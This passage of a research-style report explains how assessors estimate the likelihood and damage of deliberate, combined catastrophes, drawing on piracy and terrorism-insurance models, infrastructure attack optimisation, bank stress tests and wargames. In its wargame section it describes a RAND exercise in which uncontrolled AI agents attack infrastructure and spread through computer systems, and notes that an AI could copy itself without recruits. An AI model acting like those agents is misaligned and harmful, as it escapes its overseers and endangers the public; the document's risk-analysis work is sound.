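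Rios and Rios Insua end the regress when the defender has no more information to use. The defender then uses a distribution that favours no answer and checks whether the recommendation depends on it. In their example, an agency is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the attackers can analyse its decision as it would, and a 20% chance that they are a second type it knows less about. It has no idea what attackers of the first type believe the agency expects them to do, so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and stops there.

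In 10,000 runs, the first type of attacker attempted a hijacking 84% of the time and the second type 39%, which gives a combined probability of 75%. At that probability, using marshals scores 74.0 on the agency's own scale and not using them scores 45.9. With the same inputs, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 31%, so the agency would use them even if it were certain that the attackers were the second type.

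### The Somali piracy study

*Adversarial Risk Analysis: The Somali Pirates Case* (Sevillano, Rios Insua and Rios, 2012) applied the method to decisions facing the owner of a Spanish tuna-fishing ship. The owner could do nothing, hire one armed guard for €50,000, hire two with better equipment for €150,000, or avoid Somalia by sailing round the Cape of Good Hope for €500,000. The pirates would see this choice and then decide whether to attack. If they captured the ship, the owner could refuse their demands, pay a ransom of €2.3 million or call the navy.

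The study estimated that an attack would succeed 40% of the time against an unguarded ship, 10% against one guard and 5% against two. It modelled the pirates as a business that liked taking risks. An attack cost them about €30,000, and they would lose two men if the crew fought them off and five if the navy came. How much they liked risk was uncertain, as were their beliefs about their chances and the owner's response. They could also attack one of three similar ships, or none. The simulation gave these results:

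| Defence | Chance of an attack on this ship | Chance that an attack succeeds | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.31% | 40% | 7.7% |
| One guard | 1.81% | 10% | 0.18% |
| Two guards | 0.02% | 5% | 0.001% |

One guard makes capture about 43 times less likely. The guard's ability to repel an attack reduces the probability by a factor of four, and pirates choosing differently reduces it by a factor of nearly eleven. An owner who used the historical average, a 0.5% chance of attack, would expect to lose about €4,600 in ransom without a guard, so wouldn't pay €50,000 for one. With the simulated probability, the expected loss is about €178,000. The study recommended hiring one guard, and paying the ransom if pirates took the ship anyway. It recommended the Cape route only for a very cautious owner.

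The 19.31% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the pirates choose among just four ships, which the study calls illustrative. With more ships, it would fall. The guard's effect on the pirates' choice is more informative than the figure itself, but it mainly benefits this owner. Many of the deterred pirates would attack another ship, so a government couldn't use the same result to estimate how far guards would reduce piracy overall.

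The smallest probability is also unreliable. The study reports 1,000 simulation runs, but a share of 0.02% would need at least 5,000, and 19.31% would need 10,000. Even in 10,000 runs, 0.02% is only two attacks. This matters to the very cautious owner because, with the study's figures, two guards would be better than the Cape route if the true chance of attack were below about 0.006%. Rare campaigns raise the same problem, so an assessor should run the simulation until it produces at least a few hundred of them.

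### Terrorism models for insurers

Insurers needed estimates of attack probabilities after 11 September 2001, and RMS launched its first terrorism model a year later. According to Insurance Journal's *RMS Unveils Game Theory-Based Terrorism Risk Model*, it covered about 1,500 American targets and 16 types of attack. Woo, who designed it, also assumed that attackers choose their targets, but he used a formula instead of simulating each attacker's decision:

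log P = a − b₁C − b₂T

P is the probability that attackers choose a target, C is the rank of its city, and T is the rank of its type, such as a skyscraper or a bridge. Each step down either ranking divides the probability by a fixed factor. If the factors were 2 for cities and 3 for types, attackers would be 12 times as likely to choose the top type of target in a top-ranked city as the second type in a third-ranked city. Woo derived the formula from the idea that attackers avoid well-defended targets, and estimated b₁ and b₂ from data and expert judgement.

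The formula only divides attacks among targets. To get an annual risk, RMS combines it with the frequency of successful events, which depends on how many attacks terrorists attempt in a year, what share succeed, and how much the government's response to one event suppresses the next. Another component, attack multiplicity, gives the chance that an event consists of several synchronised attacks.

An adversary who synchronises attacks can make same-day disasters far more likely. Suppose terrorists attempt three major attacks a year and 10% succeed, which gives 0.3 successful events a year. If these were independent single attacks, two would fall on the same day about once in 8,000 years. If a fifth of the events consisted of two or more synchronised attacks, same-day attacks would happen about once in 17 years.

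Winnan explains in *Introducing terrorism HD modeling on the Moody's RMS Intelligent Risk Platform* that RMS's older model listed only single attacks and combined them mathematically, while the new one simulates single and multiple attacks from a set of more than two million events. An assessor can do the same on a small scale with a table that gives each plausible combination of attacks its own row and probability.

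The insurers' multiplicity figures are much less useful for a pandemic combined with a grid failure. RMS estimates them separately for each type of weapon, and Touchstone, a competing model, assumes that all the attacks in a plot use the same type. Neither seems to cover a campaign that uses a different method for each disaster.

Woo also argued in Insurance Journal (2010) that more ambitious plots are easier to stop because they usually involve more operatives. If each member independently had a 5% chance of giving a plot away, a plot with four members would stay secret 81% of the time, and one with twenty members only 36% of the time. This is a good reason to give large human campaigns a low probability, but it would be a much weaker reason for an AI that could run many copies of itself without recruiting anyone.

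### Calibration and independent review

RMS can check some parts of its model against data. In congressional testimony (*Terrorism Threats and the Insurance Market*), Ulrich (2006) described a catalogue of more than 24,000 terrorist events, including about 1,000 attacks since September 2001 that were at least as serious as a car bomb. In the catalogue, for example, about 45% of such attacks by jihadists took place in a country's political or economic capital. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, Ulrich said, RMS had to rely on "supposition", informed by expert opinion and public sources.

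The frequency of successful attacks is hard to check because so few occur. According to Guy Carpenter's *RMS Global Probabilistic Terrorism Model* (2014), RMS cut its estimate of major planned attacks in the United States from four a year to three in 2012. If 10% of attacks succeeded, it would take about 140 years of data on successful attacks to distinguish those two rates with reasonable confidence. Including failed and foiled plots would reduce this to about 14 years, but only if the public knew about all of them. Ulrich said that RMS had no access to classified information, and listed undisclosed plots among the things it would most like to know about.

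A single year's outcome is very weak evidence of whether a forecast was accurate. In October 2004, Claims Journal (2004) reported that RMS considered a major attack more likely in 2005 than in 2004. The United States had no such attack in 2005. But if RMS had, for example, raised the probability from 20% to 30%, a year without an attack would still have been more likely than not.

RMS claims that all known plots and attacks since the model's launch have been "consistent with our underlying modeling principles". This is weak evidence, because the principles are broad enough to explain an attack on a famous target as seeking publicity and an attack on an obscure one as following the path of least resistance. A proper test would compare the probabilities RMS published in advance with what happened afterwards. RMS also claims to have validated its damage estimates against past attacks, which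 is easier to do but doesn't show whether the attack probabilities are right.

The main outside review, Mitchell and Silke's *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models in the Insurance Sector* (2023), compares RMS's model with Touchstone and Sunstone. It is not fully independent, since Mitchell works for Guy Carpenter, which owns Sunstone, but it criticises all three. The models rely on expert opinion and on records that mostly cover attacks that were at least partly successful, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many plots were foiled. RMS's model had about 7,000 targets and Sunstone had about 1.3 million. Only Sunstone covered shootings and attacks with ordinary trucks, which have been common in Western countries.

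When Sunstone estimates how often each kind of attack hits each kind of target, it gives an attack from the past five years a weight of 65% and one from more than 25 years ago a weight of 2%. This weighting may suit frequent, small attacks, but it is a weakness for rare campaigns. It gives almost no weight to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the best-known example of a coordinated campaign, because they are now more than 25 years old.

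Mitchell and Silke worked from the vendors' technical documents and didn't test any forecasts. They found very little academic work on how well the models perform, and proposed running all three on the same insured properties as a next step. That would show how far the models disagree, but not which is right. Insurers can tolerate this uncertainty partly because they also cap their possible losses, for example by limiting how much property they insure within 400 metres of any point. An assessor who borrows an attack frequency from one of these models should treat it as an expert's opinion and give it a wide range.

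## Searching for the most damaging combinations of failures

An assessor without a reliable probability for an attack can still work out how much damage it would do. The usual method is to assume that an attacker can disable k components, then search for the set of k whose loss does the most harm.

The worst combination of failures can be far more damaging than a typical one because engineers protect systems with backups. Suppose a system has 100 essential machines and one backup for each. If two of the 200 components fail at random, the chance that they are a machine and its backup is 1 in 199. An attacker who knows the system can pick such a pair every time. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) therefore calls random failure a poor guide to what an intelligent adversary could do.

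Finding the worst set is hard because the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the set. The 87 standalone British risks form 105,995 triples and more than 2 million sets of four. With 984 components, there are about 2 × 10²³ sets of ten, and a computer checking a million per second would need about 7 billion years to check them all.

Ranking the components by importance and taking the top k may not find the most damaging combination, because the best set of two may not include the best single choice. Brown and colleagues give the example of a town placing bomb-disposal trucks. It would station one truck in the centre, but if it had two, it would probably put them in two other places.

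### A small network solved by hand

An attacker-defender model describes the search as two nested decisions. The attacker chooses an attack x from the set X that its resources allow. The system's operator then chooses the activities y that keep the cost of the damage as low as possible, from the set Y(x) that the attack leaves available:

max over x in X, min over y in Y(x), of cost(y)

A defender-attacker-defender model adds an earlier decision, in which the defender chooses protections w within a budget W:

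min over w in W, max over x in X(w), min over y in Y(w, x), of cost(y)

Suppose four power lines supply two towns, North and South. North needs 100 units and can get up to 100 from each of lines A and B. South needs 50 and can get up to 30 from line C and 20 from line D. The operator can also move up to 20 units between the towns over a link that nobody can attack. We measure damage as unmet demand.

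If the attacker cuts C, South is 30 units short. The operator sends it 20 of North's spare units, so the damage is 10. If the attacker cuts A as well, North needs everything B can carry, nothing is left to share, and the damage rises to 30. The full results are:

| Lines cut | Damage |
|---|---|
| A, B or D alone | 0 |
| C alone | 10 |
| A and D, or B and D | 20 |
| A and C, B and C, or C and D | 30 |
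| A and B | 100 |

An attacker who can cut two lines should choose A and B. A random pair does 38 units of damage on average. Testing lines one at a time would miss A and B, since losing either alone does no harm.

If the defender can make one line invulnerable, the best choice depends on what the attacker can do:

| Protected line | Worst damage from one cut | Worst damage from two cuts |
|---|---|---|
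| None | 10 | 100 |
| A or B | 10 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 100 |
| D | 10 | 100 |

Protecting C is best against an attacker who can cut only one line, but useless against one who can cut two. An assessor should therefore solve the model for a range of attack budgets, as Brown and colleagues advise.

These models assume that the attacker sees the defences, understands the system perfectly and wants to do as much damage as possible. Brown and colleagues consider this prudent, because a less capable attacker can't do more damage. That holds only if the attacker's assumed budget is high enough and the model of the system is right.

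It also helps to list the attacks that are nearly as bad as the worst one, because an attacker who finds the worst one blocked will try another. Tönges, Härtel and Braun (2025) do this in *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* by solving the attacker's problem repeatedly, each time excluding the attacks already found. They listed between 216 and 526 attacks for each test grid, then chose protections that blocked as many as possible, starting from the worst. With the list in hand, choosing the protections took about a second on a laptop.

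### Random and targeted failure in networks

Much of the early interest in targeted failure came from physicists studying abstract networks of nodes and links. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared networks whose nodes all have similar numbers of links with "scale-free" networks, in which a few hubs have very many. They measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes. In a scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random left this average unchanged, while removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the more even networks, removing the most-linked nodes had about the same effect as removing nodes at random.

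They found the same pattern in a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Losing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the average path length, but losing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it. This could understate the danger, because removing the most connected nodes is only a rule of thumb, and some other set of the same size might do more damage.

Later work studied networks that depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which every node needs a partner in the other, as a power station needs a control computer and the computer needs electricity. The cascade starts when some nodes fail at random and their partners fail too. Any node that this cuts off from the main part of its own network also stops working. Its partner then fails, which may cut off more nodes and continue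 the cascade.

Their formulas show that if nodes have four links on average, a single random network keeps a connected core until about 75% of its nodes have failed, while a pair of interdependent networks loses its core at about 39%. The pair also collapses suddenly, with about 31% of its nodes working just before that point and almost none just after it. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) notes that an isolated network declines gradually instead. Hubs make a single network more robust to random failure but make the pair more fragile, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner.

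If real infrastructure behaved like this, the two systems would nearly always collapse together. But when a power line fails, its electricity shifts to other routes, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away, so failures don't spread from node to node like an infection.

*Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared two measures based on the network's shape with a simulation of how power flows and overloads spread, using 40 areas of the eastern US grid. Losing ten nodes blacked out 72% of demand on average under the most damaging targeting rule, compared with 20% when the nodes were random. But each measure identified a different targeting rule as the most dangerous. The correlation between lost connections and blackout size was only 0.477, and many failures that barely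 affected the connections caused very large blackouts.

Modeling the physics can even reverse the conclusion about interdependence. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, joined a model of the Polish grid to a communication network. In a version like Buldyrev's, the safest design had no connections between the two. In two more realistic versions, more connections made the grid safer because operators could use the communication network to stop overloads from spreading. More connections did harm only in an extreme version, where losing communication at a node immediately shut down its power. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that some interconnection between power grids cut the chance of a large cascade in one grid by 70%, but too much was harmful.

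An assessor therefore can't tell from a diagram of connections whether two systems are likely to fail together. That depends on whether a connection can spread a failure, help to contain it or do both, and on whether each side has backup power. In *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011) recommend using the models that engineers in each industry already trust. They write that abstract substitutes "might be useful, but we do not know". But trusted models usually cover only one industry, and Alderson and colleagues left models of several infrastructures to later work. An assessor of a combined pandemic, blackout and war has no trusted model that covers all three.

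### What a step-by-step search can miss

Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (October 2026), in *SPARC*, studied how failures in Europe's electricity grid would affect internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another. They mapped 20,085 high-voltage substations and 552 buildings that house 275 exchanges. Because one exchange can use several buildings and one building can house several exchanges, they counted "presences", each meaning one exchange at one building.

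Data on which substation supplies each building is not public, so Shreedhar and colleagues linked each building to up to three nearby substations and assumed that it loses power only if all of them fail. This gave 984 relevant substations. Cutting power to half of the presences required removing 16.2% of these substations when the most widely shared were removed first, compared with 79.3% when they were removed at random.

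Most of that gap comes from the three-substation assumption. If each substation fails with probability 79.4%, the chance that three independent ones all fail is one half, whatever the map looks like. A fairer comparison is with maps that Shreedhar and colleagues altered by shuffling the exchanges between buildings or rewiring the links to substations. On these maps, targeted removal needed 33.6% or 39.3% of the substations. The real map is therefore about twice as concentrated as chance would make it, rather than five times.

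They also compared two ways of finding the worst attack. A greedy search picks the substation whose loss does the most additional damage, then the next, and so on until it reaches the budget. An exact search finds the best set as a whole. It uses integer programming, which can rule out huge groups of combinations without checking each one. They prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, but a standard solver found the worst attack on this map. Out of about 1,392 presences, the attacks took offline:

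| Substations disabled | Greedy search | Exact search | Greedy underestimates by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 77 | 94.8% |
| 10 | 111 | 167 | 33.5% |
| 20 | 227 | 271 | 16.2% |

The greedy search does badly because of the backups. If a building has three possible suppliers, losing one of them does no damage, so the first step doesn't show which failure to add next. Similarly, in the small network, a greedy attacker cuts C first because it is the only line whose loss does any harm alone, and ends up causing 30 units of damage instead of 100.

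The result of a greedy search is therefore a lower limit on the worst damage, and an analyst should report it as "at least" that much. In this study the error was largest for the smallest attack, where an analyst would have been most likely to conclude that the system was safe. A planner who used the greedy result to choose ten substations to protect would still lose 136 presences to the worst attack on ten substations. Planning against the exact worst attack reduces this loss to 47. The best of five simple rankings reduces it to 80, so protecting substations based on a poor search can be worse than choosing them without a search.

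Greedy methods work well when each addition contributes less than the one before. Choosing which substations to protect has this property if the failures are fixed in advance, so a greedy choice is guaranteed to give at least 63% of the best possible protection. Attacks on systems with backups have the opposite property, because the last failure causes most of the damage. The same can be true of disasters. In the earlier example, where any two disasters cause 200 units of damage and all three cause 10,000, nothing suggests that a pair is special until the third is added.

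An analyst who can't run an exact search on the full problem can run one on a smaller version to see how far the heuristic falls short there. Starting the heuristic from many different pairs or triples of failures and keeping the most damaging combination found also helps. Unlike a greedy search, many exact solvers give an upper limit on the damage even if they stop early.

The best defence also depends on the kind of failure. Shreedhar and colleagues modelled a cascade that starts when the 5% of substations most central to the grid fail. These failures directly cut power to 0.1% of the presences, but once the grid splits into islands, 8.8% to 51.7% lose power, depending on which islands can keep themselves running. Protections chosen for one threat gave 0–72% of the best possible benefit against another, while a compromise set gave 62–81% against each.

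The figures are exact only within the model. Shreedhar and colleagues could check their guesses about supply for only 61 buildings, all in the Netherlands. For 58 of them, the true supplier was among the candidates. They also assume that the outage lasts 16 hours, that every building has enough fuel for 12 hours, and that a protected substation survives an attack, which is optimistic if the attacker destroys equipment.

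### A cyberattack during a heatwave

An attacker can also make a combination worse by choosing when to strike. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (Avraam, Ceferino and Dvorkin, 2022) models this for New York State's electricity grid. The attacker spends a limited budget on disabling parts of the grid, and the operator then reroutes power to limit the shortage. A heatwave in the model raises demand by 9% at every hour of the day.

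| | Peak shortage | Hours with a shortage | Share of the day's demand unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyberattack alone | 253 MW | 5 | 0.1% |
| Both together | 722 MW | 11 | 0.4% |

The heatwave does no damage by itself, but it uses up the spare capacity that would have absorbed much of the attack. Adding the two separate shortages would give 253 MW at the peak, about a third of the true figure. The gap is larger for total energy, where the combined event leaves nearly six times as much demand unmet as the attack alone.

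These shortages are far from catastrophic. The combined event affects about 79,200 of 19.8 million customers and costs the state's economy about $2 million. The abstract's figure of almost 600,000 customers matches a run in which the attacker has twice the budget. Doubling the budget raises unmet demand ninefold, so the assumed budget matters even more than the heatwave. Timing an attack to coincide with a heatwave helps most when the attacker is only just strong enough to do damage. For the most capable attacker tested, about a quarter of the day's demand goes unmet with or without the heatwave.

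The model assumes the attacker has complete knowledge of the grid and perfect timing, which probably overstates the damage. But the solution method can stop at an attack that is more damaging than similar ones without being the most damaging overall, so the true worst case within the model may be higher. Nobody can tell which error is larger without solving the problem exactly.

### Preparing a network of hospitals

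*A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* (Helfrich and Grass, 2026) solves all three stages for 62 public hospitals in a German state. The defender first divides a budget among agreements to share patients and staff, backup capacity and stronger IT security. The attacker then strikes several hospitals at once. Finally, the hospitals reschedule treatment over four months. The defender's budget covers about 20% of the available measures, and the attacker can take about 5% of the possible steps.

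The solution took five days to compute. It allocates 71.67% of the budget to cooperation, 27.39% to backup capacity and 0.94% to IT security. The worst remaining attack cuts the hospitals' capacity by up to 20% a day for two weeks. At the peak, 17.38% of procedures are late. Clearing the delays takes 76 days, and 520 procedures, or 0.32%, don't happen within an acceptable time.

A test with four hospitals shows how the measures combine. The figures are for an overall index of harm, with no preparation set at 100%:

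| Measures | Harm remaining |
|---|---|
| Cooperation only | 92.83% |
| IT security only | 86.39% |
| Backup capacity only | 39.35% |
| Cooperation and IT security | 53.90% |
| Backup capacity and IT security | 37.91% |
| Cooperation and backup capacity | 36.94% |
| All three | 15.25% |

If the three measures worked independently, together they would leave about 32% of the harm, the product of their separate figures. They actually leave less than half of that. Cooperation does little when every hospital is in trouble, but it helps much more when the other measures leave some hospitals with capacity to share. The 0.94% share for IT security is misleading by itself, because in the small test, adding IT security to the other two measures reduces the remaining harm from about 37% to 15%.

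Helfrich and Grass used real hospital data but had to construct the IT networks and their weaknesses from samples and published analyses. The model also leaves out failures that spread from one IT system to another. Its percentages are therefore better evidence of how defences interact than of what an attack on these hospitals would do.

### Why the result is not a probability

All these models calculate how much damage an attacker with a given budget would do in an attack. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to attempt the attack, so they can't be used to estimate c. They also usually assume that every strike succeeds, which means s is 100%. Brown and colleagues do this deliberately, and want civilian planners to consider "what is possible, rather than what subjective assessments indicate is likely". Game-theoretic models can predict which attack an adversary would choose, but only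 by adding assumptions about what the adversary wants.

Allowing for failed strikes can change which attack is worst. In the small network, suppose each attempted cut succeeds only 10% of the time, independently of the other. Attacking A and B then does 1 unit of damage on average (0.01 × 100). Attacking A and C does 1.2, because cutting C does some harm even if the attempt on A fails. A and B is the worst pair when every cut succeeds, but it does less damage on average than A and C when the success rate is below 12.5%.

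An assessor can still use the results to set an upper limit on the probability of a deliberate catastrophe. The assessor first decides how much damage counts as a catastrophe, then finds the smallest attack that could cause it. If the threshold in the small network is 50 units, an attacker has to cut at least two lines. Protecting line A raises this minimum to three. Suppose the annual chance of an attack by someone able to cut two or more lines is at most 1%, and by someone able to cut three or more at most 0.1%. Protecting A then lowers the upper limit on the annual chance of a deliberate catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. Those two percentages have to come from evidence about adversaries. A heuristic search isn't good enough for finding the smallest attack, because it may miss a smaller one that would do the same damage.

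## Using stress tests and exercises to find joint failures

A computer search for the worst combination of disasters can find only the links in its model, and some links would be hard to model, such as a governor and a general counting on the same medics. An assessor can look for these links by assuming that a disaster has happened and working through the consequences with the people who would have to respond.

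In an ordinary stress test, the assessor picks a scenario and measures the loss. In a reverse stress test, the assessor picks a failure and looks for scenarios that would cause it. In an adversarial exercise, a "red team" plays the attacker, choosing its own actions and adapting as the defenders respond.

In an ordinary stress test of a hospital, planners might assume three days without mains power and count the patients the hospital could still treat. In a reverse stress test, they would assume that the hospital had closed and look for what could have closed it. They might find that a blackout together with an epidemic among the staff could do so, which an ordinary test of either one would miss. A red team would try to close the hospital, and if the generators kept it open, the team would try something else.

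### Working backwards from a loss

The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, ran a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk in 2026. *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes how 110 banks each designed a scenario that would cut their capital ratio (core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) by at least three percentage points. They couldn't assume any new government support. Each bank then listed what it would do to recover.

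Many of the recovery plans relied on the same actions. Suspending or cutting dividends appeared in 59% of the plans, reducing or stopping new business in 50%, and selling portfolios or other assets in 40%. The ECB found the plans reasonable for a bank acting alone, but warned that they could work less well if many banks tried them at once. Suppose each of the 44 banks could sell loans worth €10 billion for €9.5 billion in a calm market, but for only €7 billion if all of them were selling to the same buyers at once. Adding up their separate plans would then overstate the money raised by €110 billion.

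The test also showed that several banks had implicitly treated capital losses and cash shortages as independent. They projected no meaningful strain on their cash despite large capital losses in their own scenarios, although banks that lost capital in past crises often ran short of cash as well. The median bank's liquid assets fell only from 186% to 163% of what it would need in a month of stress, still above the regulatory minimum of 100%.

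Some banks needed much larger economic shocks than others to reach the three-point loss. The ECB points out that this could mean either that a bank is safe or that its model is too insensitive to shocks. The same doubt arises when someone works backwards from a catastrophe and finds no plausible route to it. One check is to run the model on a past crisis and see whether the losses it produces roughly match the actual ones.

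A three-point loss doesn't necessarily mean a bank has failed, since a bank that started with a ratio of 15% would still have 12%. The ECB chose the target to be somewhat worse than the typical loss in past European banking crises, so the test was a search for scenarios that would cause another bad crisis rather than a collapse. An assessor interested in a triple disaster should set the target at the triple disaster itself, because the scenarios that lead to it may be quite different.

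We also can't use the banks' answers as probabilities. Of the 110 banks, 86 listed operational disruptions such as cyberattacks, but the ECB had asked each bank for the scenarios that mattered most to it, not the most likely ones.

### Rehearsing an attack on the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, holds an exercise called GridEx every two years. APPA (2025), an association of publicly owned utilities, reports that more than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII in November 2025. They practised their emergency plans for two days, and a discussion exercise followed on the third. SecurityWeek reports that gas, water and telecommunications companies also took part.

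A planning presentation by PJM (2025), a grid operator in the eastern United States, describes a GridEx scenario in which a hostile state launches physical attacks and cyberattacks after a heatwave. The scenario therefore included the adversary's choice of timing. But the planners had set out the attacks in advance, so GridEx is closer to a very large stress test than to a contest with a red team.

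One of the exercise's main findings concerned drones. Government agencies give utilities varying guidance on which laws apply to detecting drones and what technology they may use, Utility Dive reports from NERC's account of the exercise. A NERC vice president said that utilities can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". An engineering diagram would not show this legal limit, but it can be a common cause of failure. If it stops every utility from acting, an estimate that treats their defences as independent will understate the risk that they fail together.

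GridEx has also revealed links between systems. After the 2021 exercise, HSToday reported that a loss of communications could "essentially halt the grid restoration process". Communications equipment also needs power, so analysts shouldn't count the two as separate safeguards. *Energy under threat, NERC says*, published by ThreatBeat, reproduces a recommendation from the 2025 exercise that military bases and power companies build a shared understanding of how much the bases depend on the grid. This dependence could link a blackout to a war, and neither an electricity company nor an army could assess that link alone.

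### How the response can link disasters

A government's response to one disaster can cause another. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. In each two-hour run, 10 to 16 players act as the US president's most senior security advisers. In the first of two turns, a huge cyberattack has disrupted vehicles, robots, water and power and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

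The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was the attacker, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was the attacker, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. The players recognised that the government could hardly do both.

Misidentifying the attacker could therefore turn a cyberattack into a war the attacker never planned. Suppose that when an AI causes a long grid failure, the government wrongly blames a rival state 30% of the time, and one in five of those mistakes leads to war. Such a failure then brings a 6% chance of war, six times the marginal probability of war in the running example. Players also feared that other states would exploit the crisis, which would make disasters coincide without any one adversary causing them all. Some precautions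 would help regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker may control.

All four groups cared about attribution, partly because the scenario withheld the attacker's identity. In a wargame by the U.S. Naval War College (2017), by contrast, the designers told players who was behind every attack, so the game could not have shown how a mistaken attribution might lead to war. The designers acknowledged that they had given up some realism to explore their own question.

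The players' decisions are weaker evidence of what a real government would decide, because only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. The designers also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

RAND's Inverted Rook (2024) is a hypothetical campaign from Kane, Webber and colleagues' *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks*, based on published research and interviews with experts. Nobody played it, though it is sometimes called a wargame. In the campaign, an adversary invades an American ally and attacks infrastructure in the United States, first to limit the president's choices, then to delay troop deployments, and finally to turn the public against the war.

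The scenario is most useful for a joint estimate because it shows several plans relying on the same people. The president calls up National Guard units from Virginia, Maryland and Washington, while governors want to keep their troops at home for the emergency. The Guard holds much of the US Army and Air Force's medical capacity, and some of the military's part-time cyber specialists also work in security at private companies. Suppose plans for a pandemic, a blackout and a war each need 1,000 medics, and 1,500 are available. Each plan passes its own stress test with 500 to spare, but any two disasters together leave the country 500 short, and all three leave it 1,500 short.

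The length of time an exercise covers also matters. In the final phase, half of the Washington region loses power for 72 hours, but the backup power at many hospitals and other vital sites is designed to last no more than 48. In an exercise that covered only the first two days of the outage, the hospitals would appear able to cope.

Kane and colleagues cite real incidents that resemble the attacks in their scenario. These incidents support the claim that each attack is possible, but they don't show that one adversary could carry out all of them in sequence. The scenario's death toll of several thousand is also part of the story rather than the result of a calculation, so an assessor shouldn't use it as an estimate of the harm.

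### An attacker that adapts

In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a game in which members of Congress from both parties played the US government. An AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten parts of the American transport system. Five were traditional targets such as ports and railways, and five involved AI or the data it uses. To win a target, a side needed three more tokens on it than its opponent had. This is similar to a Colonel Blotto game, except that a narrow lead isn't enough to win a target.

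The Americans first spread their defences widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. The Americans then protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. The agent attacked the ports again and added those services to its targets. In the third move, it targeted undefended AI software for planning shipments, trying to corrupt the information used to make decisions rather than stop the transport itself. An assessor who had fixed the attack probabilities after the first move would have underestimated the chance of an attack on the software.

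CSIS notes that the attack on the ports resembled Volt Typhoon. But some resemblance is to be expected, because the agent had learned from Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The resemblance therefore isn't independent evidence that Beijing would act this way. The game also took place in private, so outsiders have only the organisers' account.

An AI attacker could play the same game thousands of times, which human red teams can't. But the runs would share whatever blind spots the agent has, just as identical pumps share a design fault. Using several agents with different training would be a better test. Replacing the human defenders with AI as well would allow even more runs but remove much of what the exercise is meant to examine.

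### Designing an exercise that crosses sectors

RAND has also run a biological scenario, which Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report separately from Robot Insurgency. Separate exercises can test the response to each kind of crisis, but they have the same gap as separate entries in a risk register. To find the links, the same players have to face both crises at once. An assessor could design such an exercise as follows:

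1. List the safeguards that the existing estimate treats as independent, and decide what outcome would count as a catastrophe.
2. Set the adversary's staff, money, access and preparation time using evidence about real adversaries. Test at least two levels, because the best defence may change with the attacker's resources.
3. Let the red team choose which disasters to combine and when. It should be free to wait for a natural disaster and to change its plan after seeing the response.
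4. Put all the medics, engineers, troops, fuel and spare parts in one pool, so that nobody can use the same resource twice.
5. Continue until the backups would have run out, skipping quiet periods if necessary.
6. Each time a safeguard fails, record when it failed, why, and what had already failed.
7. Repeat the exercise with new players, changing one thing at a time.

The red team can state the effect it wants, such as three days without power in one region, and independent umpires can decide whether the team achieves it. The exercise then doesn't need a workable method of attack, which would be dangerous to write down.

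Changing one thing at a time between runs of an exercise makes it possible to estimate how much a safeguard helps. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which players can identify the attacker quickly. If far fewer groups moved towards war in an otherwise identical scenario, that would be some evidence that faster attribution weakens the link between a cyberattack and a war.

### Putting the results into an estimate

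Exercises are most useful for revising conditional probabilities. Suppose an assessor thinks a campaign has a 10% chance of causing each of three disasters (a grid failure, a severe pandemic and a war), independently of the others. The chance that a campaign causes all three is then 0.1%. An exercise shows that hospitals lose power before help arrives, so the assessor raises the chance of a severe pandemic given a grid failure from 10% to 40%. If the chance of war stays at 10%, the chance of all three becomes 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.4%. With one campaign in 1,000 years on average, the annual chance of a campaign causing all three rises from one in a million to four in a million.

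The exercise gives no information about how often campaigns happen. A red team attacks every time because the organisers asked it to, so running more exercises would not change the estimate of c. Exercises can still supply inputs for a model of the attacker's decision, such as how many people a campaign would need or how likely the attacker would think it was to succeed.

Many exercises also begin after the first attack has worked. Robot Insurgency can help estimate what might follow a huge cyberattack, but not how likely such an attack is to succeed.

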